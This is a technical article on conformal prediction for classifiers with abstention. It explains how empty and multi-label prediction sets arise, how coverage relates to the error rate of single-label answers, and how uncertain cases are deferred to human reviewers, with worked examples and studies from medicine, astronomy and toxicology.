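# Conformal prediction with abstention: empty prediction sets, calibration on deferred inputs, and handing unfamiliar cases to people

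## Prediction sets, abstention and deferral

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty of a model's predictions. A classifier normally gives each input one label from a fixed list. Conformal prediction replaces that label with a prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible for the input. The user chooses a probability in advance, such as 90%, and the sets contain the true label at least that often. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the method starting in the late 1990s. It works with any classifier, however inaccurate, because it needs only the classifier's scores and a batch of labelled cases that were not used in training.

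A prediction set can hold one label, several, or none. Many systems act only when the set holds exactly one label, and pass all other cases to a person.

Multiple sclerosis usually starts in a relapsing-remitting phase and can progress to a secondary progressive one, where most current drugs do little. Neurologists recognise the change about three years late on average. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Swedish registry data to identify the phase at each hospital visit. It outputs a set containing one diagnosis, both, or neither. A clinic could act on a single diagnosis, but a neurologist would have to decide when the set contains both or neither. The team aimed for sets that contain the recorded diagnosis 93% of the time and tested them on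 28,323 visits. The set contained only the correct diagnosis at 92.1% of visits, only the wrong one at 7.3%, and both at 0.5%. It was never empty. A neurologist would therefore have received 150 visits, while 2,073 wrong diagnoses would have gone through without review.

A stricter coverage target splits the cases between the model and human reviewers very differently. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) classified 794 prostate biopsies as benign or cancerous with a target coverage of 99.9%. The system flagged 175 for human review and made one mistake on the rest. When the same model had to label every biopsy, it made 14 mistakes. Empty sets did occur in a harder task, grading the cancers on a five-step scale with a target of 67%, where ten of 354 biopsies received no grade.

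Abstention is the system's refusal to answer. Deferral is abstention followed by handing the case to a person, so every input is either accepted (answered by the system) or deferred. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) state that the usual rule for two labels is to act if the prediction set holds one label and defer if it holds two or none.

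### Building the sets

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) give a recipe for classifiers.

1. Train the model, then take n fresh labelled cases. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number for how badly its true label fits the input given what the model has learned. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for the true label.
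3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up", and α is the permitted rate of misses, so that 1−α is the target coverage.
4. For a new input, score every candidate label in the same way and keep each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

Nine calibration cases are enough to work through the procedure by hand. Suppose their true labels score 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, so the model gave the true label a probability of 0.98 in the best case and 0.30 in the worst. At α = 0.1 the rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the ninth score, 0.70, becomes the threshold. A label stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.30. With two possible labels, an input the model splits 0.90 to 0.10 gets a single-label set, and one it splits 0.62 to 0.38 gets both labels. No set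 can be empty at this threshold, because the likelier of two labels always has a probability of at least one half, but a larger α can lower the threshold enough to allow empty sets.

Nine calibration cases are also the fewest that can support a 90% target. At α = 0.05, the rank would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so every prediction set contains every label and is valid but useless. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

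### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, and the theorem behind the method is that coverage is at least 1−α:

P(true label ∈ prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

The theorem requires cases to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of cases as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, as do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Switching to a new scanner or a different hospital can violate it.

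If the new case is exchangeable with the nine calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. The threshold is the largest calibration score, so the new score exceeds it only by ranking tenth, which has a probability of one in ten. With probability nine in ten, the true label scores at or below the threshold and stays in the set. The "+1" in the rank formula counts the new case among the rest. Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

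The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces poor scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise. The sets are then random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. They still satisfy the guarantee, but they contain no information about the input.

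The probability in the theorem is an average over two things. The first is the random draw of calibration cases. A particular set of nine cases yields a particular threshold, whose coverage over all future inputs may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without tied scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(9, 1). Mean coverage is 0.9, but the chance that coverage falls below 0.8 is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage shrinks to about one percentage point.

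The guarantee also averages over all inputs, and a larger calibration set does not change this. A system can meet a 90% target while missing nearly everyone in one small group of patients, if it misses hardly anyone else. Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets in which one class is rare, such as fraudulent card payments or failing truck parts. A system could meet a 90% target by covering 96% of the common class and under 1% of the rare one. Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, computes a separate threshold from the calibration cases of each class. In their benchmark, it raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

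Even within a class, errors can be concentrated in a few patients. In the multiple sclerosis study, 118 patients, 3.3% of those tested, accounted for 56.8% of the visits that the model wrongly labelled secondary progressive. For most of these patients, the model had predicted secondary progressive disease before it was recorded in the registry, and Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent errors may be late diagnoses. Such cases still count as errors because coverage, like any accuracy figure, measures agreement with the recorded label.

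### Selective prediction

Letting a classifier abstain is an older idea than conformal prediction. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to do it in 1957, and the field that grew from this work is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed amount c to an abstention. If the most likely label has probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p is greater than 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it answers if it is more than 80% sure.

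In the nine-case example, the conformal rule has the same form as Chow's rule. With two labels and a threshold of 0.70, the prediction set contains a single label exactly when the likelier label has a probability above 0.70. Chow's rule gives the same cutoff if the penalty for abstaining is 0.30 times the penalty for a wrong answer. It derives the cutoff from that penalty and assumes that the probabilities are correct, whereas conformal prediction derives it from past scores and a permitted miss rate, without that assumption.

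Two quantities describe how a selective system performs. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which it acts without a person. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs:

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | system answers).

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the answer rate. A system can usually lower this risk by answering less often. If the nine calibration cases come from a two-label task, a system that answers all of them gets one wrong, the case where the true label had a probability of only 0.30. If it answers only when its highest probability is above 0.70, it accepts six cases and gets all six right. Nine cases are weak evidence, though, and using the same nine to set the threshold makes the result look better. The prostate system showed the same tradeoff on real data,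 erring on 1.8% of biopsies when it answered all of them and on 0.16% of those it accepted when its answer rate was 78%. The multiple sclerosis system, at the setting its developers chose, had an answer rate of 99.5% and a selective risk of 7.4%. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting the error rate against the share of rejected inputs, so that users can see the tradeoff at each setting before choosing one.

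Coverage alone does not determine either quantity. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The system's coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of its prediction sets contained both outcomes, so its answer rate was 27.3%.

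Systems abstain for different reasons, and the reason matters to whoever receives the case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous when it lies where classes overlap, as with a patient midway between two phases of a disease, or where mislabelled training examples have made the boundary between classes unclear. An input is novel when the training data contained little or nothing like it, because such inputs are rare or because the data have changed since. More training data of the same kind may not help with a truly ambiguous case, but a specialist who has seen similar cases may find a novel one easy.

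Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply this distinction to prediction sets, where they take two labels to mean ambiguity and an empty set to mean novelty. Singh and colleagues also take an empty set as a sign of an atypical or out-of-distribution input, one from a source or class that the training and calibration data do not represent. If they are right, a single procedure both picks out the cases to defer and sorts them by cause. The four steps of the algorithm do not guarantee this, because a set is empty whenever every label scores above the threshold. With scores built from the model's probabilities, an input that sits between several familiar classes can also produce an empty set.

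With more than two labels, the deferral rule must also specify how large a prediction set can be before the system defers. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, point out that a plain refusal to answer corresponds to either an empty set or any set with more than one label, so it discards information that the set contains. A short list of candidates may be all that a specialist needs. Rabanser describes a looser rule, in which the system abstains if the set is empty or larger than a limit the user chooses.

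### Calibration

Chow's rule is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: among all the inputs to which it assigns 80%, it should be right on 80%. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of the gap. For a model that outputs a confidence f(X), with Y equal to 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise,

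ECE = E | P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X) |.

Real data rarely contain many inputs with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group inputs into bins by confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weight it by the bin's share of the inputs, and add up the results. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 80 inputs and is right on 85% of them, and assigns 60% confidence to another 20 and is right on 40%. The binned error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. This single figure doesn't show that the gap is four times as large in the smaller group as in the larger one.

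Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the binned error never exceeds the true ECE, and they construct a model with a binned error close to zero and a true ECE of one half. They also prove that when a model's confidence varies continuously, no method can certify a low ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions. The binned error can be estimated reliably, but a low value does not establish that the true ECE is low.

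Choosing which cases to defer requires a model to give riskier inputs lower confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model may not do this. If half of all inputs are positive, a model that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every input the same confidence and so provides no basis for choosing which to defer. Rabanser shows that the common calibration repairs, which adjust all confidence values while keeping their order, leave ranking errors unchanged.

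### Two words with two meanings

Papers on selective prediction, including Rabanser's thesis, use "coverage" for the share of inputs that the system answers. The preterm-birth system had a coverage of 27% in that sense and about 90% in the conformal sense. Chzhen and colleagues note that some authors also use the word for the error rate of the sets. Below, "coverage" always means the probability that a prediction set contains the true label, and "answer rate" means the share of inputs that the system answers.

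"Calibration" is also ambiguous. Olsson and colleagues call their conformal predictor well calibrated because its miss rate matches the permitted rate α, which is a statement about coverage. Below, calibration means agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The calibration set is the held-out data used to set the conformal threshold, and even a badly calibrated model can reach its target coverage with one.

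## How empty prediction sets appear as the target coverage changes

Lowering the target coverage lowers the conformal threshold to a smaller calibration score. Any label that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one, so a prediction set can lose labels but never gain them. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, call such sets nested. At a very high target, the set for an input holds every label, and it shrinks as the target falls until it is empty.

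We can use the nine calibration scores from earlier (0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70) to trace how prediction sets change with the target coverage. Suppose the model gives the two labels of a new input probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Their nonconformity scores, one minus the probability, are 0.40 and 0.60. A second input, with label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, has scores of 0.10 and 0.90.

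| α | Target coverage | Threshold | Set for the 0.60/0.40 input | Set for the 0.90/0.10 input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.70 | both labels | likelier label |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.45 | likelier label | likelier label |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.30 | empty | likelier label |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.08 | empty | empty |

### Confidence and credibility

Conformal p-values give the same sets without a new threshold for every α. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of scores at least as large as its own, counting its own score along with those of the calibration set:

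p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the score of y) / (n + 1).

A label has a small p-value when few calibration cases fit their true labels as badly as the input fits that label. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above α.

For the first input, two calibration scores (0.45 and 0.70) are at least 0.40, so the likelier label has a p-value of 3/10. Only one score (0.70) is at least 0.60, so the other label has a p-value of 2/10. The prediction set therefore contains both labels when α is 0.1, only the likelier label when α is 0.2, and neither when α is 0.3. A set becomes empty once α reaches the largest p-value among the labels for that input.

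Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call that largest p-value the input's credibility. The input's confidence is one minus its second-largest p-value, which is the highest target coverage at which the set holds a single label. The first input has a credibility of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.8, and the second has 0.6 and 0.9. A system that acts only on single-label sets would therefore accept the first input when α is at least 0.2 but less than 0.3, and the second when α is at least 0.1 but less than 0.6. An input goes to a person if α is below its range, because a second label still fits, or above it, because even the best label doesn't fit well enough.

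Either number can measure uncertainty on its own. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) uses confidence this way for galaxies whose true type is in doubt.

### Targets below the model's accuracy

The top label is the one to which the model gives the highest probability. If every prediction set contained the top label, every set would be right whenever the top label was right, so coverage would be at least as high as the model's accuracy. If coverage is lower than accuracy, some sets must therefore lack the top label, and their share of all sets is at least accuracy minus coverage.

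With one minus the probability as the score and one threshold for all classes, the top label always has the lowest score and is the last to leave. A set without it is empty. There is also an upper limit, because an empty set always misses the true label, so empty sets can't be more common than misses. Together,

accuracy − coverage ≤ P(empty set) ≤ 1 − coverage.

The upper limit, P(empty set) ≤ α, holds for any score. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it for predictors that break ties between scores at random, which makes the miss rate exactly α. The true label's p-value is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is at or below α with probability α. A set is empty only when every label's p-value is at or below α, including the true label's, so the probability of an empty set cannot exceed α. Split conformal prediction without ties comes close to this miss rate, since its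 average coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1).

Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs and the user asks for 80% coverage. With a large calibration set, between 15% and 20% of the prediction sets will be empty. If a better model raises accuracy to 99%, at least 19% will be empty. Improving the model at a fixed target therefore produces more empty sets, whereas a user would expect a warning signal to appear less often as the model improves.

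The multiple sclerosis classifier described earlier, which produced no empty sets, did not meet this condition because its accuracy was just below its 93% coverage target.

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, give an example of the empty sets that result when the target is far too low. They predicted which of 569 breast tumours were malignant from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The model was a Bayesian logistic regression, and the conformal step used its probability for a label as the measure of fit. With a target of 80%, coverage averaged 81.2% over 50 random splits of the data. The prediction set was empty for 18.6% of the tumours and never contained both labels. Only 0.2% of the single-label sets were wrong, so nearly all of the misses were empty sets.

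For comparison, Fong and Holmes built ordinary Bayesian sets, which contain the fewest labels whose probabilities add up to at least 80% and so can't be empty. The sets covered the true label 99.0% of the time and held both labels for 5.9% of tumours. Of the single-label sets, 1.1% were wrong. These figures imply that the model's top label was right for at least 93% of tumours, far above the 80% target.

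The empty sets still did something useful. A clinic acting only on single labels would have deferred about three times as many tumours with the conformal sets as with the Bayesian ones, and made about a fifth as many errors per answer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a review costs, and nobody choosing "80% coverage" would guess that they had chosen it. (What remains of α after the empty sets goes to wrong single labels, and the section on the error rate among single-label answers turns this into a formula.)

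Shafer and Vovk explain why a valid method can behave like this. A 95% guarantee describes the procedure over many cases, so it allows individual sets that are certainly wrong because they are empty, or certainly right because they contain both labels. Once the user sees such a set, 95% is no longer a fair betting probability for that case.

Testing a range of α values before deployment would reveal empty sets. In *Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) did this for classifiers made of fuzzy if-then rules on small public datasets. They plotted the share of non-empty sets alongside average set size and looked for the α at which every input still receives at least one label. They warn that a large α very easily produces trivial results.

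### Two classes: no labels or both, never a mixture

In a two-class problem, the two probabilities add up to one, and so do the two scores. A set contains both labels only if both scores are at or below the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 0.5. A set is empty only if both scores are above the threshold, so the threshold must be below 0.5. A single threshold can therefore produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both.

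Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove the same for class-conditional sets, where each class has its own threshold, a minimum probability of t₁ or t₂. If an input qualifies for both labels, its two probabilities are at least t₁ and t₂, so t₁ + t₂ is at most 1. If an input qualifies for neither, t₁ + t₂ must exceed 1.

The inputs affected are also the same in both cases, and the model is equally unsure of them. In the nine-score example at α = 0.1, the threshold of 0.70 gives both labels to every input whose top probability is 0.70 or less. At α = 0.3, the threshold of 0.30 leaves every input whose top probability is below 0.70 with no label. The two groups differ only in inputs whose top probability is exactly 0.70.

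Fong and Holmes also asked for 80% coverage on a second dataset, 195 voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Of the prediction sets, 7.0% were empty and 0.3% held both labels, and 12.4% of the single-label answers were wrong. The model was right on somewhere between 81% and 89% of recordings, so the target was only a little too low. The few two-label sets don't contradict the argument, because the figures average over 50 splits with different thresholds and the method also refits the model for each candidate label. The empty sets clustered where the model's probability was close to one half. For the tumours, where the target was much too low, the probabilities behind the empty sets were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model was presumably fairly sure about some of those tumours.

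In particle physics, *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) maps the average set sizes of several classifiers at a 90% coverage target. In a region where two of them can no longer separate the classes, one frequently returns both labels and the other more often returns none. The paper interprets the first pattern as intrinsic ambiguity and the second as an inability to tag either class with confidence. If both classifiers use one minus the predicted probability as their score, a simpler explanation is that the first has a score threshold above one half and the second has one below it.

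With three or more classes, empty and multi-label sets can occur together. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 0.40 to be included in the set. An input with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 receives two labels, while one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 receives none, though it is more ambiguous. Sadinle and colleagues simulated three overlapping classes. When they required 80% coverage within each class, part of the input space had no label and no part had more than one. At 90%, the unlabelled part, which they call the null region, was smaller, and another region had several labels. At 95%, the null region was gone.

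The null region can remain even when the target is high. An empty set is possible only if the minimum probabilities for the classes add up to more than 1, and one very distinctive class can be enough to push the sum over that limit. In a dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, Sadinle and colleagues required 98% coverage for each species. The minimum probabilities were 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660. The first species is so easy to recognise that even a probability of 0.99 is unusually low for it. Their data on abalone, a shellfish, produced no empty sets at a lower target of 90%. The task was to sort 4,177 animals into three age groups that overlap heavily. The single minimum probability was 0.217, below one third, so at least one label always qualified, and the average set held 1.78 labels.

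Separate thresholds also weaken the accuracy condition. Suppose a common class needs a probability of 0.8 to enter the set and a rare one needs only 0.1. If the model gives an input 0.7 for the common class and 0.3 for the rare one, the set contains only the rare label. The most probable label is missing, as the condition requires, but the set isn't empty.

### Reading an empty set as a sign of novelty

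Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues take two labels to mean that an input is ambiguous and an empty set to mean that it is novel. As shown above, this interpretation doesn't hold in general for two-class systems that use one minus the probability as the score, because the same input would be ambiguous at a 90% target and novel at 70%. Sadinle and colleagues list three causes of null regions: a low coverage requirement, well-separated classes, and anomalous inputs that fit no class. Only the last is novelty, and we can't tell from an empty set alone which cause produced it. In their three-class simulation at 80% coverage, the null region included points where all three classes were about equally likely and points where two classes were.

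The half of the interpretation about ambiguity also has weak support. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* reports that Hagos and Lundström (2025) compared set sizes with human annotations on several datasets with overlapping classes and found at best a weak correlation.

Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, trained a classifier to sort the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, such as exploding stars, into seven classes. They kept 289 spectra from 11 other classes out of training. At a target coverage of 80% (α = 0.20), 40% of the spectra from these unknown classes received an empty set. At 90% (α = 0.10), 77.5% of the spectra from unknown classes received a single label, compared with 89% of those from known classes.

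The classifier was right on 86.6% of test spectra from known classes, so at an 80% target the accuracy condition implies that at least 6.6% of these spectra also had empty sets. The 40% rate for unknown classes was therefore higher, perhaps by as much as a factor of six. But in a survey where one spectrum in a hundred came from an unknown class, at most about 6% of the empty sets would come from unknown classes. The rest would come from objects in known classes that were hard to classify.

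Many of the misses happen because a classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, so it can't give every class a low probability at once. The closest it can come is to split the probability evenly, and it often doesn't do that for unfamiliar inputs. Sasli and colleagues describe a blazar, a type of active galaxy absent from the training classes, that the model labelled a cataclysmic variable (a kind of binary star) with a probability of 92.7%. Its prediction set at α = 0.05 contained only that label. The model gave the same label to ten of the eleven blazars in the test, with an average probability of 0.79.

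The novelty interpretation needs a score that can be bad for every label at once, such as one based on distance. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues scored a label as a good fit if the input was close to a training example with that label. An input far from all training examples then scores badly for every label, so its set can be empty even at a high coverage target. The answer rate was low, however. With 100 training examples from a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, the share of single-label sets was at most about 40% at any α. Scores based on how densely the training data surround an input work on the same principle, and a later section covers how well they perform.

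If familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, at most a share α of them can receive empty sets, whatever the score. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the system catches any minimum share of unfamiliar inputs.

### Cumulative-probability scores

A second family of scores adds up probabilities. The method ranks the labels from most to least likely, and each label's score is its own probability plus those of all the labels ranked above it. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, their scores are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00. Researchers usually call the resulting sets adaptive prediction sets (APS). Whether these sets can be empty depends on a detail in the code that is easy to overlook.

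One version adds labels to the set in order until the running total reaches the threshold, and includes the label that reaches it. The first label is always included, so these sets are never empty, as *Another Fit Bites the Dust* notes. The accuracy condition does not apply to them because the last label added can raise coverage above the target.

A stricter version keeps only labels whose running total is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, the example above gets an empty set because its first label already scores 0.70, while an input with label probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 keeps its first label. As the threshold falls, the inputs the model is surest about get empty sets first, which is the reverse of the order when the score is one minus the probability.

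The third version scores a label by adding all the probability ranked above it to a random fraction of the label's own. This removes most of the overshoot, so coverage can match the target closely. The top label has nothing ranked above it, so its score is its probability times a random number between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.60, an input with a top probability of 0.70 has about a 14% chance of an empty set, and one with a top probability of 0.95 has about a 37% chance. An input with a top probability below 0.60 never gets an empty set.

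*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the limiting case of a perfect model. With such a model, the ideal version of the randomised procedure returns the correct label with probability 1 − α and an empty set with probability α. This happens because the model gives the true label a probability of 1, so the label's score is just the random number and the threshold is 1 − α. Chance alone determines which inputs get empty sets, so a team that sent them to specialists would be sending a random sample of cases that the model had already solved. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method did not come close to this behaviour, because real models are far from perfect.

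Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023), in *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, tested a range of coverage targets with a cumulative score. Their network sorted photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven types and was right on 86.7% of 1,103 test images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets averaged 2.84 labels for images the network classified correctly and 5.54 for those it misclassified. A variant that penalises long sets reduced these averages to 1.19 and 2.35.

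Fayyad and colleagues then raised α, which lowers the target coverage, and followed only the misclassified images. At α = 0.1 the method marked many of them as highly uncertain. As α rose, uncertain images became certain, with only one label in their sets, and at still higher values their sets became empty. Cumulative sets add labels in order of probability, so a single-label set for a misclassified image always holds the wrong diagnosis, and a system that acts on single labels would act on that mistake. The team's published rule is the strict version, which explains how empty sets could arise. It would also withdraw correct answers, but the sweep does not show how many because it left out the correctly classified images.

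### Ways of filling empty sets

A system that defers everything except single labels can keep its empty sets, since it already defers those inputs. Other users need at least one label for every input. The usual remedies all add labels, so they cannot lower coverage, but the choice of remedy affects who decides the case.

The simplest way to fill an empty set is to use the label with the highest p-value, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes as natural when a definite choice is necessary. If the score is one minus the label's predicted probability and all labels share one threshold, this is the model's top label. For the breast tumours, this would have raised coverage from 81% to at least 93%, but every tumour would have had exactly one label and none would have been deferred.

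Sadinle and colleagues study a general form, in which any ordinary one-label classifier fills the null region. They prove that the average set size then exceeds the smallest possible by at most the probability of the null region. With two classes there is no excess, and every set holds exactly one label. However, filling the null region with an arbitrary class can give an equally small average size, which is a good reason to distrust average size as a measure. Many inputs in a null region are ambiguous, and giving them a single label hides that.

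Their alternative, accretive completion, lowers the minimum probabilities in small steps. At each step the algorithm picks the class whose reduction adds the fewest labels, and it stops when the minimum probabilities add up to 1 or less. For the irises, this lowered the minimum probabilities from 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660 to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Every flower then had at least one label, and only one flower, on the boundary between the second and third species, had two.

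In effect, the procedure raises the target coverage class by class until no set is empty. Sadinle and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits from postal codes, with 7,291 training and 2,007 test images. They started from a 95% target for each digit, which left some test images without a label. Once the procedure had filled these empty sets, coverage was 98% and the average set held 1.27 labels. Many of the images that gained several labels only at this stage were hard even for a person to read, which is further evidence that ambiguity can cause empty sets. A rule that gave each of these images only its most likely label would have hidden that ambiguity.

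When all classes share one threshold, completion lowers it to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, unless it is already lower. With ten digits, the prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 10%. Sadinle and colleagues instead recommend a separate threshold for each class, especially when there are many classes.

The opposite remedy is to replace an empty set with one that contains every label. Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, do this in a prototype that predicts whether patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. Their score is one minus the predicted probability, and their target coverage is 80%. When a set is empty, the prototype replaces it with a set of both outcomes and recommends closer monitoring or further tests. With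 two classes and this score, the convention does little harm, because empty sets and two-label sets both come from probabilities near 50%. It may also have rarely been needed, since the two leading models were right for 77.8% and 70.4% of the 27 patients, and a target above their accuracy did not force any empty sets. With a distance-based score, the same convention would be a mistake, because it would give patients unlike any in the data the same set as patients who resemble both groups.

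Fong and Holmes suggest returning the model's probability in place of an empty set. A doctor who receives "0.55" for one tumour and "0.93" for another can tell that the first is a close call and that the second got an empty set only because the target coverage was unnecessarily low.

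## The error rate among single-label answers

A 90% coverage guarantee averages over prediction sets of every size, so it does not ensure that 90% of single-label answers are right. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, warn that the error rate of single-label answers almost always exceeds α, often by a lot. In two-class problems with few or no empty sets, nearly all the errors must fall among the single-label sets, because a two-label set always contains the true label.

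The preterm-birth system described earlier shows how large the gap can be. If its coverage was exactly 90%, the 10% of sets that missed the true label were all among the 27.3% that held one label, so about 37% of the system's single-label answers were wrong.

### The two-class formula

With two classes, every prediction set is empty, single-label or two-label, so the overall miss rate splits into three parts:

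P(miss) = P(miss | empty) P(empty) + P(miss | single) P(single) + P(miss | two labels) P(two labels).

An empty set always misses, so the first conditional probability is 1. A two-label set never misses, so the last is 0. If the overall miss rate is exactly α, what remains is α = P(empty) + P(miss | single) P(single), and therefore

error among single-label answers = (α − P(empty)) / P(single).

Suppose a system with α = 0.10 processes 1,000 inputs and returns 40 empty sets, 900 single-label sets and 60 two-label sets. The true label is missing from 100 of these sets, including all the empty sets and none of the two-label sets. The other 60 misses are therefore wrong answers among the 900 accepted inputs, an error rate of 6.7%. The system defers the remaining 100 inputs, and 60 of their sets contain the true label, so coverage among deferred inputs is 60%.

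Other mixes of sets give very different results at the same coverage and the same answer rate:

| Empty | Single-label | Two-label | Error among single-label answers | Coverage among deferred inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 4% | 90% | 6% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage among deferred inputs depends only on the proportions of empty and two-label sets, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model's top label would have been right on those inputs. The middle row also needs a score that can produce both kinds of set, such as one based on distance. One minus the label's probability can't do this with a single threshold.

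The error rate among single-label answers exceeds α whenever the fraction of deferred inputs with empty sets is less than α. With 100 deferred inputs and α = 0.10, the error rate equals 0.10 if ten of them have empty sets and exceeds it if fewer do.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) describe the opposite extreme in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*. If α is 0.20 and 20% of the sets are empty, the empty sets account for every permitted miss. The formula gives (0.20 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0, so all the remaining answers are right, for any number of classes. Card and colleagues say only that most of them are right, which is safer for a finite batch because its miss rate can exceed 20%. They call the outcome unusual in practice, but Fong and Holmes came close to it with their breast tumours, where empty sets accounted for nearly all the misses.

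The overall error rate among single-label answers can be low even when the rate for one of the two labels is high. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, tested class-conditional sets on data from Tox21, a collection of laboratory toxicity tests. For one test, 76.8% of the sets held a single label and the rest held both. Wrong single-label sets made up 8.1% of all sets, so 10.5% of the single-label answers were wrong. Zwart's breakdown by true class implies that about 2% of the answers naming the common class were wrong, compared with about 40% of those naming the rare class, although both classes met their 90% coverage target.

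### What the guarantee requires

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for an online system, which receives the true label after each prediction and uses it for the next one. If the system also breaks ties between scores at random, its misses are independent and each has probability exactly α, so the formula is exact. The researchers acknowledge that someone who is about to see the true label has little use for a prediction.

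Most deployed systems keep one calibration set, so their actual miss rate can differ from α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues correct for this by running the system at a stricter level,

α′ = α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2h) ),

where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. With 500 cases and δ = 0.1, the correction is 0.048, so a user who wants a miss rate of at most 10% must run the system at α′ = 0.052. With 115 cases or fewer, α′ is negative and no setting works.

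With probability at least 1 − δ, the single-label error is then at most (α − P(empty)) / P(single), where P(empty) and P(single) are the frequencies of empty and single-label sets at α′. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give this bound with α′ in the numerator, but their definitions support only α. If 90% of the prediction sets hold one label and none are empty, the bound is 11.1% with α and 5.8% with α′. Prediction sets built at α′ miss the true label at a rate of about α′ on average, so a bound based on α′ would fail for roughly half of all calibration sets.

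Zwart's correction is less conservative because it uses the exact Beta distribution of coverage. With 500 calibration cases and the same δ, it allows a level of about 0.08 instead of 0.052. Any correction of this kind still increases deferral. Over twelve toxicity tests, each with 100 random splits of the data, average set size was 1.41 with no correction, 1.54 with Zwart's, and 1.78 with a cruder correction similar in form to the square-root formula above.

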